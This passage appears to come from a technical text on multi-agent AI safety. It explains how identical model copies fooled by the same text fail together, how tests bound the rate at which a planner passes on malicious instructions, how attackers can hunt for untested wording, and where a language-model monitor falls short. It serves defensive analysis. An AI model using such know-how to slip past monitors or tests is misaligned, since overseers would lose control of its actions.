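Identical weights can also make agents fail together. Suppose each of three copies approves a harmful change with probability 1%. If their errors were independent, all three would approve it one time in a million. But if they all read the same misleading text, one that fools one copy may fool the others, and the chance that all three approve could be close to 1%.

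Tests can estimate such probabilities, subject to the same errors as the fitted robot models. If a planner passes on none of 200 malicious instructions, the upper limit on its probability of passing one on is about 1.5% at 95% confidence. At 1,000 malicious messages a day, a 1.5% rate would mean about 15 failures a day. The limit holds only if future messages resemble the test messages, and an attacker can look for wording that the tests did not include.

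A monitor that reads the agents' messages can catch some of these failures, but it can prevent harm only if it blocks a call before the gateway carries it out. If the monitor is itself a language model, only tests can show how many harmful calls it misses.
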